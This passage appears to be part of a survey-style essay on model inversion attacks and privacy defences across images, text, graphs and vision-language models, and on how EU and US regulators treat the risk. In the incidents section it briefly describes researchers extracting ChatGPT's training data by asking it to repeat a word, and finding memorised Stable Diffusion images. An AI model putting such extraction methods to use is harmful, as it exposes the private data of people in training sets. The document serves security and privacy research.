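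Eguard, another text defence, passes embeddings through an extra network that removes information about the exact wording. With Eguard, the attacker recovered only about 4% of the text, and the embeddings kept more than 98% of their performance on other tasks. It added a one-time training overhead of 1.6 to 3.4 times.

The surveys disagree about whether regularisation, one of the few defences for language models, works. Fang and colleagues describe regularisation and early stopping as reliable ways to limit leakage. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which dropout, weight decay and early stopping made no difference to how readily a model revealed a secret phrase planted in its training text. Differentially private training reduced the measure of this leakage from 31.0 to 2.8 and raised the test loss by 8%.

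A graph model learns from records and the links between them, such as friendships in a social network, and an attacker usually wants to recover the links. One defence, GRASP, adds noise to the embeddings of the people or items in the graph. On a network of scientific papers, GRASP lowered the attacker's score from 95.8% to 74.8%, where random guessing would score 50%, and the model's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.5%. Other methods give less consistent results. MC-GPB, which limits what the model retains about links, reduced accuracy by 3% on the same network but by 16.8% on another graph with the same setting.

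Researchers have published attacks on vision-language models, which process both images and text, but hardly any defences specific to them. Zhou and colleagues describe five attacks on such models or related systems. One of them, SMI-AW, reconstructs training images from the words a model produces in response to an image, giving more weight to words that depend on what the image shows. LeakyCLIP extracts training images from CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in the same space. CapRecover recovers captions, but not the pictures themselves, from the features that a user's device sends to a language model in the cloud. The survey has sections on defences for images, text and graphs but none for vision-language models. These models are also much larger than face classifiers, so full retraining would often cost too much.

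Work on speech is harder to count. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes audio among the kinds of data that attackers target, but it also counts gradient inversion, so its totals can't be compared with those above. Fang and colleagues sort attacks on deep networks into images, text and graphs, with no category for speech.

### Incidents and demand

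Companies have more reason to pay for a defence if they expect an attack. As evidence of a practical threat, Fang and colleagues cite case studies on ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion. Researchers got ChatGPT to reveal training data by asking it to repeat a word many times. For diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, they generated many images from the same caption and looked for groups of at least ten nearly identical images, a sign that the model had memorised a picture. Both cases involve widely used products, but they are researchers' demonstrations of training-data extraction. They don't show that anyone has used a face classifier to reconstruct the faces in its training set for criminal purposes.

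A white-box attack could easily go unnoticed, because attackers who have a model's parameters can run the whole search on their own computer, where the owner sees no queries. Public incident reports are therefore a poor guide to how often white-box attacks happen. Black-box attacks leave more evidence, because they need many queries and often submit unusual images.

The people at risk are also in a weak position to ask for protection. Fang and colleagues point out that people may not know which models have learned from their data and can't check whether the owners have protected them. A defence costs the owner money and makes the model less accurate, while the people in the photographs bear most of the harm if it is missing. Without legal pressure or publicity, an owner may see little benefit in adding one.

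### How regulators treat the risk

Data protection law could change this. In 2018, Veale, Binns and Edwards argued that a model open to inversion may itself count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The people in the training set would then have rights over the model as well as the photographs. Fang and colleagues are cautious, noting that a model's vulnerability is hard to measure and worrying that treating models as personal data could hold back technical development. They recommend that owners adopt reliable defences or restrict access, and call for new privacy laws that cover models.

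In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, rejects the assumption that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract people's data from it, directly or through queries, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. The board names model inversion among the attacks that a model owner's tests may need to cover.

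Under this approach, an owner who claims a model is anonymous needs evidence. A low score under one standard attack would be weak evidence, because several defences did much worse when researchers adapted the attack. The opinion therefore gives owners a reason to test more thoroughly but doesn't require any particular defence. An owner can also accept that the model contains personal data and follow the usual rules for handling that data.

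The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies model inversion as a form of data reconstruction in its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The taxonomy gives developers common terms for attacks and countermeasures, but it is voluntary guidance and doesn't limit how much information a model may leak.

### Whether the supply fits the threat

Having few defences may be reasonable if the standard experiments exaggerate the danger. Smith and colleagues describe the usual attacker as "a powerful adversary" who has the model's parameters, a generator and substantial extra data. Of the 21 image attacks that Fang and colleagues list, 11 exist only in a white-box version. A company that keeps its model on a server and only answers queries doesn't face those 11 attacks unless the parameters leak.

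Such a company can also use ordinary security measures, such as requiring accounts, limiting the number of queries, returning less detailed scores and looking for suspicious patterns. BREP-MI needs at least 10,000 queries per person, so with a limit of 100 a day for each account, an attacker using one account would need more than three months to target one person. Zhou and colleagues think a provider can see large numbers of queries, but they consider it an open question whether it can detect inversion without disturbing legitimate users.

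However, interface-only access does not rule out white-box methods. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that an attacker who has copied a model through its interface can use the copy for inversion. LOKT does this with labels alone. The attacker can reuse the same substitute models for every target, so limits on queries give less protection when one set of queries serves a thousand reconstructions.

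The assumption about public data is realistic for faces but more doubtful for specialised images with no public equivalent, such as photographs of a company's unreleased products. A generator trained on other pictures may not be able to produce anything close to these.

The existing defences therefore suit some uses better than others. A service with few users, strict query limits and no public data that resembles its own may need little beyond good access control. An attacker may be able to extract the parameters of a face classifier inside a phone app and can download a face generator, so the white-box experiments are a fair model of that threat. The classifier's developer can choose from about a dozen retraining-based methods, but few of them have been tested against an attack adapted to them.
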